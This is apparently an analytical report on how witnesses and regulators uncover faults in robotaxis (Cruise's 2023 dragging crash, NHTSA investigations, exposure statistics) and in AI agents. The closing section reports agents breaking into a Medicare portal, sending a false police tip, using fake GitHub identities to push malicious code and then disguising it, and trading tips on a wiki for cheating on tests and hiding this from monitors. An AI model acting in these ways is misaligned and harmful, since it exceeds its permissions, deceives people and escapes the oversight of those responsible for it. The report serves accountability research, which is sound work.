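Cruise planned to be more open with officials. Its employees would outline the crash, play the full 45-second video and wait for questions. Several of them described this approach to Quinn Emanuel as letting the video speak for itself. Cruise held five briefings on 3 October, and the dragging came up in only one.

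| Audience on 3 October | The full video | Did anyone discuss the dragging? |
|---|---|---|
| Mayor's transport adviser, morning | Played twice, with connection problems | No |
| NHTSA, 10:30 a.m. | Kept freezing or going blank | No |
| DMV and Highway Patrol, 11:30 a.m. | Disputed | No |
| CPUC analyst, by phone, about 12:30 p.m. | Not shown; the two sides disagree about whether Cruise offered it | No |
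| City transport agency, police and fire department, 3:30 p.m. | Played as many as six times without trouble | Yes, after the officials asked |

The people who prepared for the NHTSA meeting knew how much the dragging mattered. In their notes, Cruise's deputy general counsel calls the robotaxi's second movement the "biggest issue candidly", and Wood had an answer ready on why it happened. But Wood presented from home on a poor connection. The video kept failing, and Wood paused it after the impact to take questions and never restarted it. The regulators did not see the second movement or ask about it, and Cruise did not mention it.

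Someone at that meeting said that driving the car would be the worst thing to do while a person was trapped under it. Participants disagree about whether Wood or a NHTSA official said it first. Quinn Emanuel thinks the remark was probably about keeping the car still for the rescuers. It still gave Cruise an obvious chance to say that the car had already moved, but nobody did. Weeks later, when the company learned that it might lose its permit, its lawyers worried about how the remark would look.

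Accounts still differ on how much of the video the DMV saw an hour later. California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) states that the footage ended with the robotaxi's initial stop, which is consistent with either a shortened clip or a full video that froze. Most of the Cruise employees present said they had shown the full video, but one agreed with the DMV. A search of Wood's computer did not resolve the dispute. The Highway Patrol, whose officers were also present, supported the DMV's account (CalMatters, 2023).

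Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had probably played the full video, or tried to, and that the officials had probably not been able to see the end of it. The firm also called the argument over which video Cruise showed "beside the point", because nobody had told the DMV about the dragging. That is surely right, since one sentence would have been enough to tell them. Some employees were apparently glad that nobody had asked. Two gave Quinn Emanuel secondhand accounts of a colleague's relief after the meeting, and one recalled the words "we dodged a bullet".

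Poor coordination explains part of the silence. The vice-president who led the briefing for the mayor's office said she learned of the second movement by watching the video there. The chief legal officer claimed to have left the DMV meeting still unaware of the movement. Cruise sent different people to each briefing, and nobody was responsible for making sure they all knew the facts.

At 3:30 p.m. the internet connection held, and a city official asked whether the video really showed the car moving "with the woman underneath it". Cruise's team said yes. Two of its four members had never seen the full video before either, and one compared the moment to a "jolt of lightning". The video was clear enough for anyone who could watch it to the end, so Cruise's plan could have worked. But the plan made disclosure depend on a home internet connection and on officials continuing to watch after a distressing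 impact.

### The written reports

Under federal rules at the time, Cruise had one day to file a written crash report with NHTSA, and the form called for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". A paralegal who had not heard about the dragging wrote the description. The deputy general counsel, who had discussed the dragging that morning, approved the draft, and Cruise filed it at 2:37 p.m. The report covered the robotaxi's movements only up to the impact, and Quinn Emanuel found no sign that anyone had discussed adding what it did afterward.

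Another report was due ten days after the crash. The paralegal asked colleagues for updates, "in particular, any status on the ped?" One replied, "Unfortunately no", referring only to the woman's medical condition. Cruise then told NHTSA that it had no updates and repeated the original description. Its 30-day report, filed on 3 November at the urging of General Motors, was the first to disclose that the car had pulled her forward.

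The DMV did not receive even an incomplete description of this kind. California had a form for crashes involving autonomous vehicles, but Cruise understood it to apply only to vehicles operating under a testing permit, and the robotaxi was operating under a commercial one.

### How the dragging became public

The bystander video online showed the robotaxi in its final position, with the woman trapped beneath it. No viral clip showed the car dragging her there, so anyone watching would have assumed that it had stopped where it hit her.

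One of Cruise's engineers saw that this video could still expose the company. At 6:56 a.m. on 3 October, the engineer pointed out in the crisis channel that the street had visible markers. Even without engineering knowledge, someone with Cruise's footage up to the collision could see where the robotaxi was when it hit her, find the same markers in the social media video and measure how far the robotaxi had travelled from there.

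There is no record of anyone outside Cruise comparing the two videos. Reporters saw the company's clip only by screen share and could not keep a copy, so they had no easy way to compare them. The bystander's video was genuine and public, but it could not prove anything about the dragging without footage that Cruise controlled.

The news came out through officials instead. Some Cruise executives had not wanted to show the video to the city's transport agency, which they regarded as an opponent likely to leak. On 4 October, the day after the agency saw it, Aaron Peskin, the president of the city's Board of Supervisors, told a Forbes reporter that the robotaxi had dragged the woman "an additional 20 or more feet". Quinn Emanuel does not identify Peskin's source, who had most likely attended the city briefing or heard about it.

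The reporter asked Cruise for a chance to view the video and check Peskin's claim against the "complete stop" line. Cruise chose not to reply because it wanted to avoid new coverage, and it stopped showing the video to the media. Forbes published the story on 6 October with a headline that attributed the claim to a "local politician". Quinn Emanuel believes this was the first public report of the dragging.

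The California DMV says it learned of this only "via discussion with another government agency", which its order does not name. By the end of 3 October, NHTSA had a copy of the full video and three city agencies had watched it, so any of the four could have told the DMV.

On 10 October the DMV asked Cruise for complete footage from nine cameras. Three days later Cruise showed it a longer video from six, leaving out the lower front cameras, which had the clearest view of the impact. The officials objected, and Cruise uploaded the 45-second version the same day. At a meeting on 16 October the officials accused Cruise of misleading them, and a Highway Patrol official later said they felt "punked".

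NHTSA learned of the dragging from the file that Cruise sent it at 1:40 p.m. on 3 October. On 16 October it opened a preliminary evaluation into how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians, citing four incidents. Cruise had reported two of them, including this crash, and the other two had appeared only on social media. Bystanders therefore helped to widen the investigation, though they had not exposed the dragging.

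The dragging came to light because Cruise briefed several public bodies separately and could not control what they told each other. The failed connections kept three audiences from learning about it for a time, but the city officials and NHTSA each discovered it independently. If the DMV had been the only regulator, it might have continued to believe that the robotaxi had stopped and stayed put.

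Journalists had to request the agencies' records of the crash. On 27 October, three days after the DMV suspended Cruise's permits, Koebler (2023), in *Cruise incident (Department of Motor Vehicles)*, used California's public records law to ask the department for all recordings and written reports of the crash.

### Suspension, recall and fines

In the weeks after the crash, Cruise kept expanding and began driverless rides in Houston (Michigan Public, 2023). On 24 October, the California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. Twenty-one minutes after receiving the order, Cruise published a blog post that described the dragging.

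Two days later Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide. On 2 November it filed a recall of 950 automated driving systems, with a software change that would have kept the robotaxi still after the collision. By January, 11 employees involved directly or indirectly in the briefings had left, and Cruise had announced it was cutting 24% of its workforce. General Motors was also sharply cutting its spending on the business, according to Fortune (2024).

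The CPUC ordered Cruise to explain why it should not face sanctions for giving incomplete information and making misleading public comments. In response, Cruise offered to pay $75,000 and to report more data on collisions and stopped cars.

In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over its incomplete crash reports. NHTSA said it discovered the omissions by watching the video it had requested. Cruise also amended four reports on other crashes to add detail, which suggests that its reporting problems were not limited to the October crash.

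Under the settlement, Cruise also had to tell NHTSA how many vehicles it was running, how far they drove and which traffic violations it observed, none of which the Standing General Order requires.

In January 2024, Liedtke (2024) reported that the Justice Department was also investigating the crash. That November, Cruise admitted submitting a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. Under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors would not pursue the charge if Cruise cooperated, set up a safety compliance programme and reported to them every year.

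### Did Cruise mean to mislead?

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but found that the evidence so far did not establish that Cruise's leaders or employees had intended to mislead regulators. Ten months later, Cruise accepted responsibility for a charge that seems to contradict that finding. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the company had given NHTSA a false record "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence the investigation".

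The two are easier to reconcile than they look. Quinn Emanuel judged all of Cruise's dealings with regulators on the evidence it had in January 2024, while the charge concerned a written report. Prosecutors later obtained interviews and some privileged documents. The charge also covers intent to "influence" an investigation, which may be broader than intent to deceive. Cruise made its admission in a settlement that avoided a trial, so no court tested what any employee was thinking.

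Quinn Emanuel's best argument is that a company trying to hide the dragging from regulators would not have sent the full video to NHTSA the same afternoon, or replayed it for city officials who might pass the news on. This is strong evidence against a plan to conceal the dragging from every agency. It is weaker evidence that Cruise was candid with each one, because employees can hope a regulator misses something without planning to hide it. It also does little to excuse the written report, since a lawyer who knew about the dragging had approved a description that omitted it.

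Bryant Walker Smith, a specialist in the law of automated vehicles, pointed out in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that the investigators, Quinn Emanuel, were hired by Cruise and General Motors. The firm's report quotes Cruise's internal messages at length. But it contains nothing about General Motors' own discussions and almost nothing about the contacts between the two companies, even though General Motors urged Cruise to disclose the dragging in the 30-day report. Smith also criticised the heavy redactions in Exponent's analysis, which hide even the number of cameras on the car.

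The criticism is fair, but the report is still useful. Quinn Emanuel published many messages that embarrassed its clients, and prosecutors gave Cruise credit for the thorough investigation and for making its findings public. The timeline is more trustworthy than the conclusion about intent because it rests mostly on timestamped messages. The conclusion required judging people's motives, and the clients had a great deal to lose from an unfavourable judgement.

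Smith considered Cruise's treatment of the press and public the worst part of the affair, and the evidence of intent is much stronger there. Senior leaders knew about the dragging, discussed whether to correct the public statement and decided not to. The head of communications justified this by writing that Cruise had "no obligation to share anything with the press". Smith pointed out that Cruise had already shared misleading information with the press.

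Smith also objected to how people now remember the crash. Smith considers the phrase "a driverless car dragged a pedestrian" as incomplete as Cruise's first statement, because it leaves out the human driver who hit the woman and fled.

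## How much outside witnesses reveal and how much they miss

City officials exposed the Cruise dragging after watching the company's own video, while the Atlanta school bus investigation began with a stranger's phone video. The form NHTSA completes when it opens an investigation now has a "Prompted By" field, which gives the source of the first information, so the agency's files help show how often outsiders play a part.

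### What prompted six federal investigations

The table covers six preliminary evaluations of Cruise, Zoox and Waymo that NHTSA opened between December 2022 and January 2026. The agency may have opened others. An "SGO report" is a crash report that the company itself files under the Standing General Order.

| Opened | Company and subject | "Prompted By" | What NHTSA had at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
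| December 2022 | Cruise: hard braking and stalled cars | SGO Report Review | 3 crashes reported by Cruise, and an unknown number of stalled cars |
| October 2023 | Cruise: caution around pedestrians | SGO and social media reports | 2 crashes reported by Cruise, 2 public videos |
| May 2024 | Zoox: sudden braking | SGO Review | 2 crashes reported by Zoox |
| May 2024 | Waymo: unexpected driving | Incident reports | 17 crashes reported by Waymo, 5 other incidents from public sources |
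| October 2025 | Waymo: school buses | Media Reports | 1 incident |
| January 2026 | Waymo: child struck in Santa Monica | SGO Report | 1 crash reported by Waymo |

The form had no such field in 2022, so the first entry comes from the document that closed the case. That entry understates what outsiders contributed. NHTSA (2022) started with three crash reports, each about a Cruise car that braked hard and was then hit from behind. But the investigation also covered cars that had stopped in the road. NHTSA had learned of those from Cruise, the media and two San Francisco transport agencies, and it could not say how many there had been.

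With that correction, company reports helped to start five of the six investigations and outsiders helped to start four. Six cases are too few for percentages to mean much, but the two sources reported different kinds of incident. The Standing General Order requires companies to report crashes, and every crash in the table came from a company report. The incidents without a crash came almost entirely from outsiders. In the 2023 Cruise case, for example, the two videos that NHTSA (2023) found on public websites showed cars encroaching on pedestrians without hitting them.

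Crash reports can also reveal faults that no witness would recognise. In the Zoox case that NHTSA (2024) opened, anyone who saw one of the two motorcycle crashes would probably have blamed the rider for following too closely. The agency could see the pattern because it had both reports. By the time NHTSA (2025) closed the case, it knew of four such crashes.

Outsiders can also petition NHTSA to investigate, which gets them an answer, whereas the agency can ignore a clip on social media. In September 2026 NHTSA received a petition that alleged Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones and linked to three videos as evidence. NHTSA (2026) opened a review in October to decide whether to grant the petition.

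### The 2024 investigation of Waymo

The investigation that NHTSA opened on 13 May 2024 drew on both kinds of source more than any other in the table. It began with 22 incidents (NHTSA, 2024). Waymo had reported 17 of them, all crashes in which its cars hit things such as gates, chains and parked vehicles. NHTSA found the other five in public sources, and these included cars driving towards oncoming traffic and entering construction zones. Waymo's first recall over construction zones on freeways came two years later.

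Waymo replied that it was proud of its safety record over "tens of millions of autonomous miles" and was making more than 50,000 passenger trips a week (Krisher, 2024, *Waymo self-driving cars probed by government over crashes*).

Ten days after opening the case, NHTSA (2024) sent Waymo a letter that added nine incidents to the list, three from Waymo's crash reports and six from the public. Eleven of the 31 incidents now came from the public, and the letter linked to a post about each one on YouTube, Reddit, X or Instagram. One was apparently the San Francisco drive past the unicycles. Another showed a Waymo in Phoenix that kept leaving its lane while following a trailer carrying a tree.

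Some of this evidence had little detail. NHTSA listed one Reddit post that alleged a problem at a San Francisco junction on "Wed 5/15 around 5:44", with little other information. But with a place and a time, the agency could order Waymo to identify the car, explain the software's decision and hand over its own video.

The last item on the list was a crash into a utility pole in Phoenix on 21 May, two days before the letter. NHTSA had a YouTube video of the crash but no number yet for a report from Waymo. Outsiders can therefore help even with crashes, because their video may reach investigators before the company's report.

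By the end of the investigation, the 22 incidents had grown to 367 reports, 109 of them involving crashes, according to *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators*. One crash caused an injury. Waymo issued two recalls during the investigation, and NHTSA closed it without further action.

The second of those recalls, in May 2025, covered 1,212 vehicles that might hit chains and gates. NHTSA had cited seven such collisions in its letter, and Waymo later told the agency about nine more. Waymo said in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) that it had already identified the problem and was working on updates when the investigation began. The company finished installing the new software in December 2024 and decided on the recall more than four months later, "to fulfill relevant regulatory reporting obligations". If that account is right, the investigation did more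 to put the fault on the public record than to get it fixed.

### What the companies' own files added

The 2023 Cruise investigation grew even more. NHTSA started with four incidents, and Cruise then searched its files and found 2,759 reports about how its cars behaved around pedestrians or after a collision. Cruise classed 1,113 of these as involving a conflict with a pedestrian, according to NHTSA (2025). Five of the conflicts ended in a collision and three in an injury.

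The braking investigation grew from three crashes to 7,632 hard-braking events, including ten crashes to which NHTSA decided Cruise's cars had contributed. NHTSA (2024) explained that the events met thresholds such as the rate of deceleration, whether or not the braking was appropriate, so a hard stop for a child counts the same as a hard stop for nothing. The 1,113 conflicts are not all faults either. But a company can search for every event of a given kind, which outsiders can't do.

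The failures that outsiders notice most may also not be the ones that injure people. San Francisco's residents and officials complained loudly about stalled Cruise cars, which were easy to see. NHTSA reviewed the stalls and found none that had led to a crash or an injury, and Cruise's recall in August 2024 dealt with the braking. The review didn't settle whether stalled cars delayed ambulances, which was the fire department's main worry.

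Sometimes a company finds a fault without any help. On 20 April 2026, a Waymo safety committee began reviewing six cases from Phoenix in which its cars had driven past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones. The committee restricted freeway driving until the company had made changes. It did so again after the seven Bay Area cases of 18 May. These dates come from Waymo's own *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). If they are right, the company was dealing with the problem a month before passengers' complaints about it made the news.

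The fault was found early, but the incidents continued. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, followed by three on 9 November. Waymo recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles and is keeping them off freeways as an interim remedy. A second recall covers cars that failed to stay stopped when a police officer signalled to them, and Waymo was still working on a fix for that at the end of November.

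### A crash that Waymo reported itself

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl who was running across the street near her elementary school in Santa Monica. She had minor injuries. Waymo told NHTSA about the crash the same day and filed its formal report on 28 January, the last day allowed. NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation that day.

The company reported this crash itself within hours, so no outsider had to expose it. The company deserves credit for that, although it could hardly have kept the crash quiet, since it happened at drop-off time with a crossing guard nearby and the police came to the scene.

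Outside evidence matters more for judging Waymo's defence. The company said its car had slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting the child, and that its peer-reviewed model estimated an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. Wessling (2026), in *NHTSA to investigate Waymo after an AV hit a child*, pointed out that these claims were difficult to verify because Waymo had not released a video.

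A video could at least have shown how far away the car was when the girl came into view, which is the most important input to the 14 mph estimate. With that distance, an independent engineer could have tried other assumptions about how quickly people react.

In Waymo's comparison, the human driver presumably also starts at 17 mph, but NHTSA is asking whether the car should have been going more slowly. Braking distance grows with the square of speed. Slowing from 17 mph to 6 takes a distance proportional to 17² − 6² = 253, while stopping from 15 mph takes one proportional to 15² = 225. If the braking was steady, a car going 15 mph that braked just as hard from the same spot would have stopped before it reached her.

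NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) reports that a school zone with a 15 mph limit ended about 40 feet before the point where the Waymo hit the girl, and that the limit there was 25 mph. The published figures don't show that the Waymo broke either limit, since a car leaving the zone at 15 mph can gain 2 mph within 40 feet. But comparing the Waymo with a human driving at the same speed leaves out the main question, which is whether that speed was appropriate so close to a school zone.

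A school surveillance camera filmed the crash. The NTSB used that footage and video from the car, and its description differs from the first official one, by NHTSA. NHTSA wrote that the girl had run out from behind a double-parked SUV. The NTSB wrote that five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign, and that the girl got out of the last one and ran between it and the SUV in front. If anything, a queue of cars outside a school in the morning is a clearer warning than a double-parked SUV that a child may step out.

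The NTSB also gave the car's speed as 17 mph but did not give a speed at impact. Waymo's figure of under 6 mph therefore still comes only from the company, though investigators can check it.

### The chance that anyone exposes a fault

NHTSA's files contain only the crashes and clips that somebody reported. Simple probability gives a rough idea of how many others there could be.

Suppose outsiders expose each occurrence of a fault with probability *p*, the chance that every step of the exposure chain succeeds. One occurrence stays hidden with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* separate occurrences all stay hidden with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Outsiders therefore expose at least one with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

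The next table applies the formula to a fault that occurs 200 times. The values of *p* are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

| Chance of exposure each time | Chance that at least one of 200 comes out | Average number that come out | Occurrences before exposure is more likely than not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 87% | 2 | 69 |
| 0.2% | 33% | 0.4 | about 350 |
| 0.01% | 2% | 0.02 | about 6,900 |

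Outsiders who catch only 1% of a fault's occurrences are still quite good at revealing that the fault exists. If they catch only 0.01%, it will almost certainly stay hidden. Bystanders with phones can therefore help reveal conspicuous faults, but they are nearly useless for obscure ones.

The public will also badly underestimate how common a fault is, even after witnesses expose it. People who see two clips of the same mistake will think they are isolated lapses, though the mistake may have happened 200 times.

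Expanding the fleet helps less than it seems to. If Waymo runs five times as many cars, a fault with a *p* of 0.2% will be exposed about five times sooner, but it will still have to occur about 350 times before exposure is more likely than not.

The Cruise pedestrian case roughly matches the middle row. NHTSA had two public videos of conflicts without a collision, and Cruise's files later showed 1,108 such conflicts. Two in 1,108 is about 0.2%, but this figure is very rough. NHTSA probably did not search for every clip, and many of the conflicts may have been minor or the pedestrian's fault. The true chance that public video captures a serious mistake could therefore be several times higher, though probably not anywhere near 50%.

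Zoox's 62 cases of wide turns provide a real value for *n*. Even if outsiders had a 1% chance of exposing each case, the chance that they would have exposed at least one was only 46%.

The formula assumes that occurrences are independent and that *p* stays the same, and neither is quite true. Once one case is in the news, people start looking for others, as Austin's school district did when it searched its old bus footage. Later cases are therefore easier to expose than the formula implies, so the formula is most useful for the period before anybody knows what to look for.

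### Counting incidents that nobody reported

The formula starts from a guess about *p*, while a method called capture-recapture tries to estimate the total from the records themselves. Ecologists use it to count animals they cannot see all at once. For example, they catch some fish in a lake, mark them and put them back. If 30% of the next catch is marked, the first catch was probably about 30% of all the fish in the lake.

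With robotaxis, the two catches would be two lists of incidents. Here is an invented example. A company reports 60 stalled cars in a city, outsiders report 40, and 12 appear on both lists. The company has therefore reported 12 of the 40 stalls that outsiders know about, or 30%. If it has reported 30% of all stalls, the total is 60 ÷ 0.3 = 200. The usual way to write this is:

60 × 40 ÷ 12 = 200

The two lists contain 60 + 40 − 12 = 88 different stalls, so 112 are on neither. Because these numbers are small, the usual formulas for sampling error show that the true total could easily be anywhere between about 120 and 270.

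A more serious problem is that the method works only if the lists are independent, meaning that an incident on one list is no more or less likely than any other to be on the second. Robotaxi records often aren't independent. For example, a viral clip can prompt a company to look up the trip and file a report it would not otherwise have filed.

Suppose this happens with 12 of the outsiders' stalls that the company had missed. The company's list grows to 72 and the overlap to 24, so the estimate becomes 72 × 40 ÷ 24 = 120. The true total is still 200 and the lists still contain 88 different stalls, so 112 are missing from both. But the estimate now implies that only 32 are missing. When one list takes stalls from the other, the estimate comes out too low, and oversight looks better than it is.

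The estimate is also too low when the two sides have no contact but the overlap between their lists comes mostly from conspicuous cases. A stall at a busy junction in the afternoon is likely to be on both lists, while one in an empty side street may be on neither.

Other problems push the estimate up. An analyst who fails to recognise that two entries describe the same event will undercount the overlap. Finding only 8 of the 12 matches would raise the estimate from 200 to 300. Missed matches are a practical risk with the federal crash files because the public version omits the day of the crash.

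Lists that cover different kinds of incident also share too few entries. In its 2024 letter to Waymo, NHTSA listed 20 incidents from company reports and 11 from the public. No incident appeared on both lists, so the formula would require dividing by zero. The lack of overlap doesn't indicate how many incidents remain hidden, because Waymo had reported crashes and the public had mostly posted incidents that didn't involve a crash.

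The method is most likely to work where both sides separately record the same kind of event. California's new reports on stuck vehicles might make this possible if a city keeps its own log of blocked streets. Even without estimating a total, the city could check what share of the cases in its log also appeared on the company's list. A share of 95% would suggest that the company's list was nearly complete, while 30% would be a reason to investigate.

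Company lists can have gaps. NHTSA penalised Cruise over reports that lacked details of known crashes, but a crash missing from the files altogether would be much harder to discover.

Ordinary crash statistics have gaps too. Police records leave out many minor collisions because the drivers settle privately or one of them leaves. Robotaxi companies must report many such collisions, so comparing their reports with raw police figures would make human drivers look safer than they are.

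### Places and hours without witnesses

The chance that a fault is exposed depends heavily on where and when it happens. Most of the well-known clips come from places full of people or cars, such as a road beside a university, a freeway in heavy traffic or a street near a World Cup match. The Los Angeles police standoff happened at 3:40 a.m., but a car chase and a line of police vehicles had already drawn onlookers.

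Some faults occur mainly when few people are around. If a car handles a certain kind of unlit roadworks badly, the average *p* for all failures can't be used to estimate the chance that anyone will find out.

Official witnesses are just as unevenly spread. A city with bus cameras like Austin's or a reporting form like San Francisco's may record more failures simply because it looks for them. As Waymo expands, a lack of complaints from a new city is therefore weak evidence that its cars drive well there.

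In August 2023, the City and County of San Francisco (2023) sent NHTSA comments on an exemption for the Origin, a shuttle Cruise was planning. It argued that crashes alone could not show whether driverless cars were safe so early in their use. It wanted data on warning signs such as near misses and sudden braking, and it knew of no state or federal agency collecting data on the new hazards. It asked NHTSA to consider this when setting conditions for approval.

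Such data would fill many of the gaps that witnesses leave, because a car records its own hard braking at any hour and on any street. The data would also include many harmless events, like the 7,632 braking events in Cruise's files. Someone would have to separate the faults from the good reactions, and only the company currently has the logs to do that.

### Clips, miles and the companies' figures

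A collection of clips also cannot give a failure rate, because it leaves out the trips on which nothing went wrong. Suppose ten alarming videos of Waymos had appeared in one month in the spring of 2024, when Waymo was providing 50,000 trips a week. That would have been about one video for every 20,000 trips, though many viewers would have concluded that the cars were out of control. Even that figure would not have been the failure rate, since most failures go unfilmed, so the clips alone could not have shown whether the cars drove very well or rather poorly.

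Trends are just as hard to interpret, because the fleet keeps growing and people may film more as robotaxis become controversial, or less as they become familiar.

Companies respond to witnesses' videos with crash rates. Waymo says its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, a claim Rivers mentioned when reporting the two recalls of November 2026. This is a fair reply to anyone who uses a few videos to argue that robotaxis are more dangerous than human drivers. The figure accounts for distance driven, and serious crashes are hard to hide because they lead to injuries, police reports and insurance claims. Waymo's cars very probably do crash less than human drivers, and video clips can't disprove that, however many there are.

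But the comparison covers only crashes. Of the 367 reports in the 2024 Waymo investigation, 258 involved no crash. A robotaxi that drives towards oncoming traffic, passes a stopped school bus or holds up a fire engine does not change the crash rate unless somebody gets hit. There is usually no human rate for these failures either, because nobody counts how often people do things like drive on the wrong side of the road without consequences.

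A fleet-wide average can also hide a serious weakness in rare conditions. Waymo recorded 11 incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 9 November 2026. None caused a collision or an injury, so they did not appear in its crash statistics. Waymo still considered the problem serious enough to stop freeway trips nationwide.

Calculating a useful rate for such failures requires knowing how often the cars met the situation in question, and only the company knows that. California's reports on stuck vehicles and mileage are enough to calculate a basic rate for stalls, but for wrong-way drives and illegally passed school buses, the public still has only video clips, tickets and whatever a company discloses in a recall.

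## AI agents whose harm outsiders cannot see or trace

An AI agent is an AI system that completes tasks by taking actions on its own, such as browsing websites, sending messages or running code. When an agent misbehaves, there are usually no bystanders to see it and no markings, like those on a robotaxi, to show which company is behind it. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and the British government's AI testers disclosed a series of cases of agents misbehaving, nearly all from tests and internal work.

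In some of these cases the harm was unseen, meaning nobody outside the organisation running the agent noticed it. In others it was untraceable, meaning somebody saw what happened but could not tell that an AI agent had done it, or whose agent it was. Working this out is called attribution, and a robotaxi's number plate makes it easy. Unseen harm breaks the exposure chain at its first two steps, when someone has to be present and notice, while untraceable harm breaks it at the third, when the witness has to identify the operator.

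### The Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from an Australian health statistics agency, it broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November.

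OpenAI's security team had a record of the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. It sent the email to an inbox meant for security tips from the public and described the matter as a "security vulnerability". The agency's staff first saw the email the following afternoon and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

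Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September, Australian time. He said nobody's personal information was believed to be affected at that stage, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that the incident might also have compromised three other government systems.

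Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to come forward (Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*), and the dates support that. OpenAI sent its email 83 days after the breach, and it already had a written record for the last 29 of those days. The public learned of the breach after 97 days.

Nobody in Australia appears to have noticed the breach before Services Australia read OpenAI's email. The agent left traces when it created a small test file on the agency's server and read it back. Services Australia might have found signs of this in its own systems, but it had no reason to look before then.

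### A false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic had told the model to make up example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Either a filter or a staff member marked the tip as spam. Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

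Unlike Services Australia, the police had received something they could read. But a false tip from an AI agent looks much like one from a prankster, and nothing about it would have led the police to Anthropic. Treating it as spam was sensible, but it made the police unlikely to find out where the tip came from, because people rarely investigate spam.

The police called the delay unacceptable and said such cases "involve real victims, grieving families". Anthropic said this and similar incidents had minimal real-world impact. Both views are reasonable, since the tip did little harm only because nobody acted on it. If it had been more convincing, detectives could have spent almost twelve weeks on a lead that Anthropic's own records showed to be false.

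### Fake accounts on GitHub

In a third case, outsiders noticed much more. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times in July with seven models. The agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI gave them access to the live internet to download tools, and switched off the filters developers use to block cyberattacks.

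AISI's *Incident Report* describes how, between 25 and 28 July, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. The agent researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. A member of the public who was also suspicious opened the code only in an isolated environment built for the purpose.

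AISI found out separately. On 28 July its security team noticed data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. Staff soon discovered the malicious code and ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. The agent's dispute with the project was already over by then, so the maintainer very probably noticed the code before AISI did.

The maintainer was a good witness but had no way to identify the agent. The accounts posed as people, and there is no sign that anything public linked them to AISI. Someone who guessed that an AI was behind them might still have complained to the wrong organisation, because Anthropic had made the model but AISI was running it. With a robotaxi, a witness can complain to the company named on the door, because Waymo both develops its driving system and runs its cars.

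AISI published its report on 4 August, ten days after the first of these actions. By then it had told GitHub, contacted the people affected, and worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left on the site. Removing this material was the safe thing to do, but it also removed public traces that outsiders could have compared with AISI's account.

### The German wiki

DseWiki is an old German programming wiki that anyone can edit. It had received about 20 edits in the decade before OpenAI's agents began using it as a message board, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Over about two months, the agents made more than 15,000 edits. They exchanged tips on cheating on the tests OpenAI was giving them and on hiding the cheating from human monitors (Nolan, *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, 2026).

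The wiki's moderators noticed and were deleting pages by June. About half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, but this was a weak hint, since anyone can register an account in a company's name.

The Nightingale Collective, a group of independent researchers, did most of the tracing of the posts to OpenAI. They rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* reports that they also found related traffic from the service that fetches webpages for ChatGPT, and visits from internet addresses associated with OpenAI. The posts stopped abruptly after visits that appeared to come from OpenAI, which the researchers took as evidence that its employees had discovered the activity and shut the agents down.

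Each clue could have another explanation. For example, an ordinary ChatGPT user can make the fetching service visit a page. Together the clues are persuasive, but firm confirmation came from inside the company. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about the wiki for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. It acknowledged the incident on 5 September, the day after the researchers published their report.

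As in Austin, one public case prompted people to look for more. Within hours of the report, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent AI researcher in Germany, set an AI agent to search the web for odd names and phrases that OpenAI's agents had used. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported that he and other volunteers had found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class. Most finds were only a handful of posts, and much of the work lacked independent confirmation. For most of the sites, the volunteers could not tell which company's agents had written the posts.

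### Cases that only the companies reported

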